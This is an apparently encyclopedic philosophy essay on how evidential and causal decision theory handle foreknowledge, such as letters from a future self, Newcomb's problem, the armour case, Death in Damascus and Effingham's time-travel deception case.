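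Spencer would repair the theory by changing the chance. A *crystal ball* is anything in the present that gives information about a part of the future that is still undetermined, such as a piece of magical quartz or a time traveller's memory. Spencer, who takes the term from the philosopher Ned Hall, argues that crystal balls are impossible. If so, a letter that really gives the information that the coin lands tails shows that the outcome was never open. The chance of heads is then 0%, not 50%, and the bet is worth −$50 even on a theory that uses only chances. Ruling out crystal balls also protects a rule about belief that Spencer calls the Present Principle: your confidence in anything should match what you expect its present chance to be. A genuine letter about a coin with a 50% chance of heads would be a counterexample to that rule.

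This has the odd consequence that two identical coins, flipped in the same way, could have different chances of landing heads because someone has sent back a letter about one of them. Gallow points out that it can be rational to take the possibility of foreknowledge seriously whether or not foreknowledge can exist. Even if crystal balls are impossible, a sensible person might have good evidence that they are holding one, and they would still need to know whether to bet.

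Gallow leaves the chance at 50% and changes what you hold fixed when you imagine acting differently. Suppose you turn down a bet on heads and the coin then lands heads. The philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser noticed that people will say you would have won if you had bet, not that you would have had a 50% chance of winning. They keep the result fixed because betting would not have affected it. Gallow's general requirement, *Causal Independence*, is that when you ask what would happen if you did something, you keep fixed every fact that your choice does not causally affect. In the causal formula from earlier, betting would now bring about $100 in every world where the coin lands heads and −$50 in every world where it lands tails, including the worlds where you don't bet. You are certain of tails, so the bet is worth −$50.

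A weaker requirement, *Strong Centering*, would not be enough. It applies only to the act you actually perform: if you do bet, then what would happen if you bet is simply what does happen. Rabinowicz favours a version of this idea that uses "centred" chances, which depend on what happens after the choice as well as before it. Under Strong Centering alone, the bet is worth −$50 if you are going to take it, but it is still worth $25 if you aren't, because you then imagine the coin being flipped afresh. Let c be how likely you think it is that you will bet. The value of betting is

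U(bet) = −$50 × c + $25 × (1 − c) = $25 − $75c

This is above zero whenever c is less than 1/3. So someone who has firmly decided to turn down the bet would be advised to take it, even though they know the coin will land tails. Causal Independence removes the problem because how the coin lands doesn't depend on the bet in either case.

With that repair, CDT gives sensible advice about many letters. If your future self reports tomorrow's weather or the winner of a horse race, and you can't influence the result, you can treat it as known. EDT gives the same advice about the coin because, given the letter, you lose $50 if you bet.

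### Surviving a battle

The repair doesn't settle what to do when your choice affects the event in the letter. Lewis raised such a case in a 1982 letter to Rabinowicz, a critic of his theory. It is much like Ahmed's choice between drink and armour. You are about to go into battle, and armour would cost you everything you have. You also have trustworthy news from the future that you will survive, but it leaves out whether you bought the armour.

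Ahmed used the armour case against two-boxers. Lewis, a two-boxer himself, found the choice baffling and thought there were excellent reasons on both sides. If you are going to survive anyway, it seems pointless to make yourself poor by buying the armour. But buying it may be the reason you survive. Price (2011) reports in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* that Lewis wrote it was "completely unclear what conduct would be rational", and wondered whether the distinction between rational and irrational conduct breaks down in such a case.

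Gallow puts numbers on the choice. You have a 90% chance of surviving with armour and a 10% chance without it, and you care about your life ten times as much as your savings:

| | You survive | You die |
|---|---|---|
| You buy the armour | 10 | 0 |
| You don't buy it | 11 | 1 |

With no news from the future, buying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and not buying is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, so you should certainly buy.

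Now suppose you learn that you will survive, and let c be how likely you think it is that you will buy the armour. There are two possibilities left. In one, you buy the armour and survive, which is worth 10. If you had not bought it, you would have faced the battle with a 10% chance of surviving, which is worth 2. In the other, you don't buy the armour and survive, which is worth 11. If you had bought it, you would have had a 90% chance of surviving, which is worth 9. Weighting these by how likely you think they are gives

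U(buy) = 10c + 9(1 − c) = 9 + c

U(don't buy) = 2c + 11(1 − c) = 11 − 9c

Buying the armour and not buying it are worth the same when c, your probability of buying it, is 1/5. If you think you are 90% likely to buy it, buying is worth 9.9 and not buying 2.9. If you think you are only 10% likely to, buying is worth 9.1 and not buying 10.1. So under CDT, the better option depends on your forecast of your own choice, and once you are fairly sure which option you will take, that option is the better one.

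Learning that you will survive should make you more confident that you will buy armour, since most survivors will have bought it. Suppose you initially thought you were equally likely to buy or not. People with armour are nine times as likely to survive, so the news should make you 90% confident that you will buy. Even if c started at 3%, it would rise to about 22%, just above the point where CDT starts to favour buying. CDT will therefore usually favour buying for someone who forecasts their own choice, at least until they start to lean firmly against it.

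Under EDT, by contrast, you should keep your money whatever the value of c, because given that you will survive, buying is worth 10 and not buying is worth 11. But this holds only if the letter is extremely reliable. Suppose everyone who survives gets the letter, and one in fifty of those who die gets it by mistake. A person without armour who gets the letter has only about an 85% chance of surviving, because so many people without armour die. Not buying is then worth about 9.5 and buying about 10.0, so a follower of EDT should buy too. With Gallow's numbers, EDT favours going without armour only if fewer than about one in eighty of those who die get a false letter.

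Gallow defends what CDT implies about the value of each choice by asking what you would think if you were watching a friend choose. If your friend doesn't buy the armour and survives, then buying it would have left them penniless and facing a 10% risk of death, which they in fact escaped. If your friend buys it and survives, it probably saved their life. Either way, your friend made the better choice in the circumstances. People who find the armour pointless may be confusing "you will survive" with "you will survive no matter what you do". You have learned only the first, so although you can't rationally doubt that you will survive, your survival may still depend on what you do.

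The same reasoning can leave you unable to settle on anything. Suppose you must flip either a black coin, which has a two-thirds chance of landing heads, or a white one, which has a two-thirds chance of landing tails. If you flip the black coin, you win $90 on heads and lose $90 on tails. Nothing is at stake if you flip the white one. Your future self writes that the coin you flipped landed tails. If you are going to flip the black coin, you will lose $90 by doing so. If you are going to flip the white one, the letter is about the white coin, and flipping the black one would have been a good bet, worth $30 on average. With c as how likely you think it is that you will choose black, Gallow calculates

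U(black) = −$90c + $30(1 − c) = $30 − $120c

Flipping the white coin is worth $0, so flipping the black coin is better when c is below 1/4 and worse when c is above it. As soon as you settle on one coin, you have reason to prefer the other. To conclude that you should avoid the bet because the coin will land tails, you must again assume that the same coin would have landed tails whichever one you flipped.

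In *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, Gallow calls such permissions "fickle". He thinks this instability is a real defect in CDT, because it makes no sense for permission to do something to disappear when you use it. But the defect doesn't come from foreknowledge. In a much older puzzle from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, you must travel to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted you would choose. As with Johnny's button, whichever option you expect to take, you should prefer the other. If a fairy godmother instead leaves you a cake in the city she predicted, the puzzle resembles the armour case, where each choice looks right once you expect to make it.

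Letters from the future therefore don't give CDT a new kind of problem, but that doesn't settle whether a soldier should buy armour. The philosopher Adam Bales argued in 2016 that causal decision theorists can get either answer, depending on how they specify what an act would bring about. Gallow replies that the versions Bales uses to get a firm answer violate either Causal Independence or Strong Centering, and so give bad advice about one of the coin bets. If a causal decision theorist accepts both requirements, their answer in the armour case depends on what the soldier expects to do.

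### Imagining the act before you take account of the letter

Orthodox causal decision theorists update their beliefs on the letter and then ask what each act would bring about. In 2016, Christopher Hitchcock proposed reversing the order, so that you first suppose you perform the act and then update on the letter. The order makes no difference with ordinary evidence, but it can matter when the evidence concerns something your act affects.

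Gallow explains the difference with a case from Roberts. Two presents are under the Christmas tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy you both want, and the other a lump of coal. You can put a decorative sticker on either present, but it doesn't affect who opens what. Then you learn from the future that the present you put the sticker on contains the toy.

Before you learn this, there are four equally likely possibilities, because the toy may be in either present and the sticker may go on either. A causal decision theorist uses the news to rule out the two in which the sticker is on the present without the toy. In the remaining two, the toy and the sticker are either both yours or both your sister's. Moving the sticker wouldn't move the toy, so if getting the toy is worth 1 and getting the coal is worth 0, both choices have the same value, which is how likely you think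 it is that the toy is yours.

On Hitchcock's rule, you first suppose that you put the sticker on your own present. The toy is still equally likely to be in either one. You then add the news that the present with the sticker contains the toy. That means the toy is yours, so this choice is worth 1. The same steps for your sister's present give 0, so you should put the sticker on your own.

Many people will share Hitchcock's intuition, but Gallow replies, as with paying $90 to take Lefty instead of Righty, that the sticker changes what you can reasonably believe, not where the toy is. An evidential decision theorist will find this no more convincing than before. Hitchcock can't dismiss it as easily, because without foreknowledge Hitchcock's rule agrees with CDT and gives you no reason to prefer Lefty. Someone who accepts that verdict needs to explain why good news about something you can't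 change should count when it comes from the future but not when it comes from a reliable prediction.

The three cases so far come out as follows:

| | CDT using only chances | CDT with Gallow's repairs | Hitchcock's rule | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the coin | Bet | Don't bet | Don't bet | Don't bet |
| Armour | Buy | Buy if c is above 1/5 | Don't buy | Don't buy |
| Sticker | Either present | Either present | Your own present | Your own present |

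Hitchcock has a reason for starting with the act. In 1994, Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested treating a choice as an *intervention*, meaning an event that comes from outside the normal causal order. If nothing in the past causes your choice, your choice is not evidence about the past, including what a predictor put in a box. You can then choose the option you expect to leave you best off, and you will still take both boxes. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern finds this attractive but shows that foreknowledge creates a problem for it.

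In Stern's example, a pregnant woman learns from an oracle that her baby will be born underweight. The cause could be smoking or a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. If she smokes, that may explain the low weight, so the genetic condition becomes less likely. Her choice is therefore evidence about the baby's genes even if nothing in the past influenced it, because both her choice and the genes can affect the weight that the oracle described. But smoking can't change the baby's genes, so a causal decision theorist who dislikes smoking should think it absurd to start because it would be evidence against the genetic condition.

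Stern proposes treating the low birth weight as an intervention too. If something from outside the normal causal order fixes the weight, you can't infer anything about its usual causes from it, and smoking is no longer a sign that the genes are healthy. To justify this, Stern suggests that a choice is your own only if each option has the same chance beforehand, and that updating on the foreseen event in the ordinary way could make those chances unequal. Stern admits that this requirement may be too strict, since upbringing and personality seem to incline people towards some choices without making those choices any less their own.

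Gallow's more basic objection is that Stern's rule keeps fixed things that the chooser controls. Suppose you learn that your lungs will blacken, and you are confident that only smoking blackens lungs and that smoking causes cancer only by blackening them. Stern thinks you may as well smoke, because your lungs will blacken anyway. Gallow replies that if you smoke and die of lung cancer, smoking killed you, and if you don't smoke, you have good reason to think that the news was false or that you misremembered it. In another case, you can take either $1 or $100, and you learn that in ten minutes you will be $100 richer. If you keep that fact fixed while imagining each choice, taking the $1 looks as good as taking the $100. Any rule with this result ignores how your choice affects the outcome you learned about.

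### A tip about your own bets

Price thinks that news from the future should change your view of what your choices cause. Suppose God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100, a winning bet on tails pays $50, and a losing bet pays nothing. Then Satan, whose information comes from the future, tells you truthfully that when *you* bet, the coin lands tails about 99% of the time, though otherwise it does so about half the time.

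| | Expected payoff using the coin's chances | Expected payoff using Satan's tip |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | $50 | $1 |
| Bet on tails | $25 | $49.50 |

Under Lewis's own *Principal Principle*, your confidence in an outcome should match its chance unless you have what he called inadmissible evidence, such as direct news about how a chance process turns out. Satan's tip is evidence of that kind, so you should be 99% confident that the coin will land tails and bet accordingly.

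Price then adds the option of not betting. The tip is now about how the coin lands *if* you bet, so what you should believe about the coin depends on what you do. CDT uses probabilities that are not conditional on your act, and Price thinks the only one available is the coin's 50% chance of landing heads. If so, CDT recommends betting on heads. Price concludes that Lewis faces a problem whatever he recommends. If Lewis favours heads in both games, he ignores the tip in the original game, which conflicts with his own account of belief. If he favours tails in both, he abandons CDT in the new game. If he favours tails in the original game and heads in the new one, his advice changes because of an extra option that no sensible person would take.

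A causal decision theorist has a way out of this. Let b be how likely you think it is that you will bet. Your overall probability for tails is then 0.99b + 0.5(1 − b), which gives

U(bet on heads) = $50 − $49b

U(bet on tails) = $25 + $24.50b

Tails is better whenever b is above about 0.34. Since the bet is free, you should be nearly certain that you will take it, and CDT then recommends tails in both games. Price would object to b itself, on the grounds that you can't forecast what you will do while you are still deliberating. But causal decision theorists who discuss the armour case already rely on such forecasts, so they can use one here too.

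Price also has a version that this reply doesn't address. You may take an opaque box alone or together with $1,000. Someone will flip a fair coin at midnight, and the opaque box will contain $1,000,000 tomorrow if the coin lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. Satan tells you that the coin lands tails for 99% of people who take only the opaque box and heads for 99% of people who take both. The evidential values are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for taking only the opaque box and $11,000 for taking both. If your choice doesn't affect the coin, a causal decision theorist should take both, for the usual reason that this pays $1,000 more however the coin lands.

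Price thinks you should take only the opaque box, and that doing so would cause the coin to land tails. His argument starts from Hall's view that chance is a kind of expert on what your evidence supports, so when you get a tip like Satan's, you should conclude that the chances are not what you thought. Price treats causation the same way. On his view, an outcome depends causally on your act if an expert, reasoning from your position as you deliberate, would treat the act as evidence about the outcome. So when people who take one box nearly always get tails, taking one box causes tails, and EDT and CDT no longer disagree.

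In the smoking lesion case, smoking is a sign of the lesion, but abstaining wouldn't remove it. This looks like a counterexample, but Price replies that for someone deciding whether to smoke, the choice isn't evidence about the lesion. You can check this by imagining that people are assigned at random to smoke or abstain. Those who abstain would be just as likely to have the lesion as those who smoke, so the lesion doesn't causally depend on smoking, and you should smoke if you enjoy it. If people were randomly assigned to take one box or two, a predictor who relied on psychology would do badly, and Price accepts that you should take both boxes with that kind of predictor. But a predictor who could see the future would do just as well as before, and Price would then take one box.

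This test also distinguishes a genuine letter, caused by your actual choice and its results, from a forgery based on yesterday's forecast. If you decided by rolling dice, the genuine letter could still be accurate, but the forgery would not be unless the forger could also predict the dice. On Price's view, only the genuine letter could show that your choice influences what it is correlated with, and even that letter wouldn't show this if it simply told you what was in the box. Price follows the philosopher Michael Dummett in holding that you can believe you affect something only if you can't find out about it before you act. If you could, you might choose so as to break the supposed connection. Price therefore finds it unclear whether someone facing two transparent boxes could believe both the usual story about the predictor and that they had a choice.

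Two-boxers will say that Price has only changed the meaning of the word "cause". Price is happy for them to keep the old meaning if they admit that causation in that sense is sometimes a bad guide to action. Lewis allowed that chance is sometimes a bad guide too. Price compares two-boxers to someone who ignores good evidence by betting on heads again and again because the coin is fair, even though they keep losing. In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) develop the challenge into a dilemma for causal decision theorists, based on the possibility that the causal facts in Newcomb's problem are not what they first seem.

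The comparison is not quite fair to two-boxers. If we hold fixed how the coin lands, someone who bets on heads and loses would have won $50 by betting on tails, but if we hold fixed what is in the opaque box, a two-boxer who finds it empty would have got nothing by taking it alone. Price recognises that causal decision theorists might rely on this difference, and replies that, on Price's view of causation, a two-boxer who had taken one box *would* have got the million. But Price gives two-boxers who don't already accept that view no independent reason to believe this. The midnight coin may be the best case for Price, because it lands after you choose, so your influence on it would not have to run backwards in time.

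Bourne and Caddick Bourne argue that causal decision theorists can consistently keep both their theory and their usual advice when they have foreknowledge. Each side will still miss out on money that the other thinks it should have taken. They think this can make a choice look absurd without making it irrational. They don't try to show that CDT is correct, and Price's view remains an alternative. But their reply does mean that Satan's tip can't settle the dispute by itself, because the two sides disagree about what a correlation has to involve before it gives you a reason to act.

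### If history branches

All these cases assume a single timeline. If history branches, the writer is more like a very similar person who went first. If the branches split before the coin flip, the writer saw a different flip. One flip of a coin you know to be fair is no evidence about another, so you can take the bet on heads and expect to gain $25. A letter from someone who survived the battle may be equally uninformative. If some versions of you survive with armour and some without, you could expect a letter from a survivor in any case, and the ones who died can't write to you. Your own chance of surviving is still 90% with armour and 10% without, so buying is worth 9 and not buying is worth 2. Followers of EDT and CDT should both buy the armour, because the writer's survival doesn't guarantee yours.

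## What should you do when the future self reports which choice you made?

Before you choose, you might receive a letter from your future self that reports only your choice, "I took both boxes," and not what the boxes contained. In Newcomb's problem, this letter doesn't change what EDT or CDT recommends, though it looks like bad news because people who take both boxes usually find the opaque one empty.

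### Why EDT can disregard the report

Let M be the letter, A an act you might choose, and w a state of the opaque box, either full or empty. Suppose the letter depends only on your act, so that once we fix the act, it is equally likely whether the box is full or empty. In symbols, P(M | A, w) = P(M | A). Bayes' theorem then gives

P(w | A, M) = P(w | A) × P(M | A, w) / P(M | A)

= P(w | A)

The evidential formula uses only these conditional probabilities, so one-boxing is still worth $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000.

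Suppose such letters are right 95% of the time, and you initially thought you were equally likely to take one box or both. Reading "I took both boxes" lowers your overall confidence that the opaque box is full from 50% to about 6%, but only because you now expect to take both. If you suppose that you take one box, you are also supposing that the letter is wrong, and the predictor is still 99% likely to have filled the box.

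A causal decision theorist uses the overall probability, so the letter lowers the expected value of both options. One-boxing falls from $500,000 to $59,000 and two-boxing from $501,000 to $60,000, so two-boxing is still $1,000 better.

The proof fails if the predictor forged the letter. If a forged letter says "I took both boxes," you can infer that the predictor forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty. That box is empty even if you take only one box, so a follower of EDT should take both, whereas a genuine letter with the same words can call for a different choice.

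The proof also requires some chance that the letter is wrong. If you are certain that you will take both boxes, the probability of one-boxing is zero, and any probability conditional on it is 0/0, which is undefined. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses this difficulty for reasoners who can predict their own behaviour. For example, someone choosing between $5 and $10 should take the $10, but if they already know which they will take, the usual formula gives no value for the other.

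A little doubt makes the value defined, but not necessarily sensible. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, you almost always take the left path, and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged your circuits and made you insane. If you suppose that you go right, you must also suppose that you are insane, so you always go left, however good the right path is. A very reliable letter could have the same effect, because acting differently from what it reports will look terrible if you think only a breakdown could make you do so. The letter then no longer depends only on your act, because its accuracy also depends on whether you have had a breakdown.

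### A letter about where you met Death

A report of your choice can change what CDT recommends when the predictor wants to harm you. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, for example, Death waits in the city he predicted you would choose. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017) uses a version in which you are already in Damascus and can either stay or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. Death's predictions are never wrong, and surviving is worth $1,000 to you.

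Suppose a letter that reads "I fled to Aleppo" makes you 90% confident that you will flee. You should then be 90% confident that Death is in Aleppo. The causal values are

- Stay: 0.9 × $1,000 = $900
- Flee: 0.1 × $1,000 − $1 = $99

So CDT recommends staying in Damascus. If the letter had made you 90% confident of staying, staying would have been worth $100 and fleeing $899, so CDT would have recommended fleeing to Aleppo. CDT therefore recommends against whichever choice the letter reports.

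The letter makes no difference to a follower of EDT, who expects to die in either city and stays in Damascus to save the dollar. A follower of FDT also stays, because if their decision procedure output "flee", Death would have foreseen it.

Soares and Levinstein explain that Joyce thinks a causal decision theorist should keep adjusting their confidence and recalculating instead of acting on the first calculation, much as Arntzenius proposed for Johnny. Without a letter, this process ends when you are 50.05% confident that you'll stay and 49.95% confident that you'll flee, because the two options are then worth the same.

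The letter complicates this because it is evidence about how your deliberation will end. Suppose letters are right 90% of the time, whichever choice you make. If your own inclinations made you 50% likely to flee, the letter would raise this to 90%, and staying would look better again. You reach a balance only if your inclinations alone make you about 10% likely to flee, which the letter then raises to roughly 50%.

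If the letter is never wrong, there is no such balance. You will be certain you are going to Aleppo, however strongly you lean towards Damascus, and CDT will recommend Damascus. Soares and Levinstein point out that someone in this position must either do what they were certain they wouldn't do or act against CDT's recommendation.

Even at the balance, where both choices look equally good, causal decision theorists disagree about what you should do. Joyce permits either choice, while Arntzenius thinks the theory tells you only what to believe. Soares and Levinstein assume that you decide by flipping a coin weighted to match your confidence in each choice. Death foresees how the coin lands, so you die anyway, and about half the time you have also paid $1 for nothing. Soares and Levinstein regard cases like this as fatal to CDT.

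Gallow defends the value CDT gives each choice in the same way as for the armour. If you knew that Death was in Aleppo and saw a friend setting off there, you would think they would be much better off staying in Damascus, even if you were sure they wouldn't stay. Your friend can still avoid meeting Death, even though they can't avoid expecting to meet him. Soares and Levinstein would reply that anyone who stayed would have found Death in Damascus instead. This is the same disagreement as in Newcomb's problem, and the letter doesn't help to resolve it.

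### Being told that you took the $1

Reports of your choice can be puzzling even without a predictor. In another of Gallow's cases, you can have either $1 or $100, and you learn from the future that you will take the $1. Gallow thinks you should take the $100, because you still prefer more money and the news doesn't change what each option would give you. If the news is true, you won't take the $100, but that doesn't make it rational to take the $1, since people often know they are about to do something irrational.

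Gallow compares this to staying in bed on the morning of an important meeting. You tell yourself that the meeting is the only reason to get up, and that you already know you will miss it, so there is no reason to get up. This is clearly bad reasoning, since you know you will miss the meeting only because you know you will stay in bed.

The letter about the $1 is similar. If you take the $1, your future self can truthfully tell you so, and you can know it from the letter. But if you took the $100, the letter would be different or false, and you wouldn't know that you would take the $1. So what you know depends on your making the worse choice, and you shouldn't treat it as a fixed fact when you decide.

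Gallow describes how you could lose this knowledge by deliberating. You first take seriously the possibility of taking the $100, then decide to take it because it is worth more. As you see yourself acting on that intention, you become more confident that you will succeed and less confident that the letter is true. Suppose the letter left you 99% confident that you would take the $1, but the hand movement you now see is 10,000 times as likely if you are taking the $100 as it is if you are taking the $1. Your confidence that you will take the $1 falls to about 1%. By the time you have chosen, you can be nearly certain that the letter was false or that you misremembered it. The letters about the coin and the armour are different, because nothing you notice while choosing suggests that they are wrong.

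On a single timeline, nobody who receives a true letter saying "I took the $1" goes on to take the $100. Gallow's advice is therefore advice that the recipients of true letters never follow. It can still matter, because how you are disposed to respond limits which true letters you can receive:

| How you respond | True letter saying "I took the $1" | True letter saying "I took the $100" |
|---|---|---|
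| Do whatever the letter reports | Possible: you get $1 | Possible: you get $100 |
| Always take the $100 | Impossible | Possible: you get $100 |
| Always take the $1 | Possible: you get $1 | Impossible |
| Do the opposite of what the letter reports | Impossible | Impossible |

If you always take the $100, you may still get a false letter saying that you took the $1, but it costs you nothing. If you do whatever the letter reports, there are two consistent histories. In the bad one, you take the $1 because the letter says you did, and the letter says so because you took it. The description of the case doesn't determine which history occurs.

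If a predictor writes the messages, they may be able to control your choice. Demski and Garrabrant observe that they can do this by choosing among the forecasts that would come true if you heard them. But which forecasts would come true depends on how you choose to respond to them. If you always do the opposite of what you hear, an accurate predictor can't tell you their forecast. If you always take the $100, the only accurate forecast they can give you is the one you would like to hear, that you will take it.

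The same problem arises for forecasts that influence what they describe. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that several forecasts may each come true if announced, so a forecaster judged only on accuracy could pick whichever one suits it. The paper proposes that the forecaster instead give a set of estimates, selected by a mathematical rule. It may be that nobody chose what a genuine letter from next Tuesday reports, but someone who does whatever such letters report could still end up in the history where they get $1.

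### The foretold medical test

Some letters report your choice only indirectly. For example, you might read that your lungs will blacken. In Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, this news comes from an oracle who knows the result of a future medical test. Stern, as before, thinks you may as well smoke. But if only smoking blackens lungs, as Gallow assumes, the result amounts to a report that you will smoke, so you shouldn't treat it as a fixed fact when you decide, as with the $1.

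Stern also considers a version in which a genetic condition that can blacken the lungs also makes people less susceptible to cancer. In Gallow's telling, the condition is rare and blackens the lungs whether or not you smoke. If you find yourself not smoking, you probably have the condition, and smoking would have done you no harm. If you find yourself smoking, you probably don't have it, and smoking is probably killing you. As in Damascus, whichever option you expect to take, the other looks better. Stern recommends smoking in this version too.

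Stern's defence is that a choice is genuinely yours only if it is independent of everything you already have evidence about. You know that your lungs will blacken, so while deliberating you should treat your choice as irrelevant to whether they do. Stern accepts that, for all you know, they will blacken because you are going to smoke, but argues that you can ignore this possibility when you deliberate, because your choice would then not be independent of your evidence. Stern finds precedents in Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1929 that our present choices are, for us, irrelevant to past events, and in Joyce and David Velleman, who hold that free deliberators' beliefs about their own acts need not match their prior evidence.

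These precedents don't clearly support smoking. Ramsey was writing about the past, which you normally can't affect, whereas you may be about to blacken your own lungs. And if you are free to set aside earlier evidence about what you will do, you could set aside the oracle's evidence that you will smoke. You would then have no reason to assume that your lungs will blacken even if you don't smoke.

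Gallow also asks how Stern's rule would apply to a direct report of your choice. Suppose the oracle says that you will take the $100. To evaluate taking the $1, you must imagine taking only the $1 while holding fixed that you take only the $100, which is impossible. You could avoid the contradiction by first imagining that you take the $100 and then replacing that choice with taking the $1. This gives the right answer if you hold fixed only what the oracle said. But if you also hold fixed your deduction that you will soon be $100 richer, the $1 again looks as good as the $100.

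### Deciding when you already know what you will do

In *Freedom, self-prediction, and the possibility of time travel*, Fernandes (2018) argues that you can't reasonably deliberate about whether to do something if you are certain whether you will do it, unless your certainty comes from your own decision. The certainty here is practical, the kind you have when you leave a conference room for lunch and assume it will still be there when you get back, even though you wouldn't bet your life savings on it.

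Fernandes's reason is that deliberation is a way of settling what you will do, so that you can make further plans, and of coming to know what you will do. It can't do either if you are already certain what you will do. Fernandes applies this to Tim, who travels back in time to kill his grandfather, then a young man. Tim remembers his grandfather living to old age and could bring photographs and newspaper cuttings to prove it. If he follows this evidence, he will be certain that he won't succeed, so he can't reasonably deliberate about killing him. He can still think about what he ought to do, and perhaps deliberate about whether to pull the trigger.

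By this standard, a sufficiently trustworthy letter saying "I took the $1" would prevent you from reasonably deliberating about taking the $100, even though Gallow says you should take it. The conflict may be less sharp than it seems, because Fernandes allows that practical certainty depends on context. If the extra $99 matters enough to you, you might reasonably refuse to treat the letter as conclusive. But there is no limit in principle to how much evidence you could have. After hundreds of accurate letters, the two views do conflict, and Fernandes's condition doesn't cover what to do instead of deliberating. If you just go along with the letter, you could end up in the history in which you get $1.

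Fernandes uses the condition to answer an objection to the *Book of Life*, an imaginary book that accurately describes someone's whole life, including what they do after reading it. The objection is that a reader, whom Fernandes calls Osma, would try to prove the book wrong, and only a long run of strange coincidences could stop her. Fernandes replies that no coincidences are needed, because if Osma trusts the book and deliberates reasonably, she won't deliberate about doing anything that contradicts it. This explains how reports could stay accurate after being read, but it doesn't show that Osma is better off for trusting them.

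In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White accepts a more limited argument from Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi. Suppose you are deciding whether to get up and judge that you will probably stay in bed. If you got up because of this forecast, it would have been wrong, and your reason for getting up would be gone. The forecast isn't a reason to stay in bed either, since it is up to you whether to prove it wrong. So a forecast of the choice you are now making should not constrain that choice. White leaves open Levi's stronger claim that you can't assign any probabilities to your own options while deliberating.

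This argument fits the $1 case well, because the letter gives you no evidence about what each option is worth. It fits Death in Damascus less well, because there a forecast of your choice is also evidence about where Death is, and a causal decision theorist has to take that into account.

Forecasts of *later* choices are different because they can give you a reason to act differently now. White describes someone who would like to phone their mother on Mother's Day but expects to say something cruel once they are talking. It may be better for them not to call. Suppose a letter from next Tuesday says, "I phoned her and was cruel." On White's view, the report that you phoned doesn't constrain your present decision, but the report that you were cruel is evidence of how a call would go, so it is a reason not to call. Not calling would make the letter false, but that isn't a reason to call.

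White also thinks there are limits on how you may use such predictions. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to betray a friend's confidence eventually, so he reveals the secret now to impress people. He shouldn't use his expected disloyalty to get something that a loyal friend would give up. But if revealing the secret later would do much more harm, he may be justified in revealing it now to limit the damage. A letter from his future self saying "I told everyone in the end" could excuse him in the second case but not the first.

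In the draft paper *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) rejects the idea that certainty about what you will do makes it unreasonable to decide. Whether you *will* do something and whether *to* do it are separate questions, which you answer with different reasons. If you know that you will go for a walk, you still have to decide to go, because the prediction won't make you walk. A decision is pointless when the outcome doesn't depend on it. Suppose you have a 30% chance of developing a disease, and nothing you do can change that chance. The outcome is uncertain, but there is nothing to decide. You can also be certain of an outcome that does depend on your decision, because you are certain how you will decide.

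One of Hieronymi's examples is similar to a letter from your future self. A friend who knows you very well tells you that you will adopt a child. You trust your friend and become certain that you will, but you haven't decided to, because you don't yet see the reasons as your friend expects you to. As you come to see them, you only grow more confident that your friend was right. You can decide without forgetting the prediction.

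This conflicts with what Fernandes says about another time traveller, Tam, who also goes back to kill her grandfather but finds him so ill that he may not survive the winter. She takes pity on him, decides he will live, and buys him medicine. Fernandes thinks her deliberation is unreasonable because she was already certain he would survive. Hieronymi's account seems better here. If the medicine saves him, he survives because Tam decided to buy it. If she had treated the question as closed and gone home, she would not have bought the medicine his survival depended on.

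For Hieronymi, a letter from your future self saying "I took the $100" would be a happy case, in which you expect to do what you have most reason to do. "I took the $1" would be an unhappy one, because you would have evidence that you will take the $1 but more reason to take the $100. Hieronymi suggests looking for a way to avoid the bad choice. If there is none, you may have to resolve to resist the prediction, as Oedipus did. Whether this is sensible depends on who will suffer if you fail. Someone who always puts off writing reviews should turn down the next one rather than promise again to finish it on time. But nobody is relying on you to take the $100, so you lose nothing by trying.

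## Can it be rational to make a future self's bad news misleading?

On a single timeline, you cannot turn a true report from the future into a false one, but your actions could be the reason that a report was false all along. In *Time Travel*, Effingham (2020) imagines that his future self appears, dying of radiation sickness, and reports that a nuclear war will kill everyone. Nobody can change the timeline, so war looks likely. But you could produce the same scene without a war if you used torture or hypnosis to convince the present Effingham that one had taken place, poisoned him with polonium and sent him back in time. He would arrive dying and sincerely report a war that never happened, and everyone else would live. Effingham thinks it is rational to do this.

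The future self could also be your own. You would then have to ask friends to deceive you, and they would have to make you forget that you had asked.

Bourne and Caddick Bourne compare the case to the film *Timecrimes* (2007), in which Hector sees what looks like his wife falling from a roof. He travels back in time, disguises another woman as his wife and gets her onto the roof, so that the woman he saw fall was not his wife. David Lewis accused evidential decision theorists of managing the news, by which he meant arranging to receive good news about things they can't control. Hector seems to do more, because he helps to determine what his evidence was evidence of.

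Suppose you have ruled out every other way in which the report of a war could be false. Four combinations are then left to consider:

| | War | Peace |
|---|---|---|
| You deceive the younger Effingham | Possible: you tortured him for nothing | Possible: your deception explains the report |
| You leave him alone | Possible: the report is true | Impossible: nothing explains the report |

A follower of EDT should deceive him, because war is certain if you leave him alone and there is some chance of peace if you deceive him. A causal decision theorist would normally object that his beliefs don't affect whether anyone launches missiles. If war is coming, you will have added torture to it, and if it isn't, the torture was unnecessary. Two-boxers reason the same way about the $1,000. But Effingham argues that two-boxers should deceive him too, even though they should still take both boxes in the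 ordinary Newcomb's problem.

### How peace could depend on a lie

Effingham's argument starts with a bet on a healthy and determined time traveller who plans to go back to 1930 and kill his grandfather. A company offers you odds of ten million to one on his success. You are certain that he has the right man and that the grandfather won't rise from the dead. If he were planning to kill a stranger tomorrow, you should take the bet. But he can't succeed in 1930, because then he would never have been born. Something will stop him, such as a jammed gun, a fall or a loss of nerve. Effingham thinks you would be "out of your gourd" to stake your savings on him.

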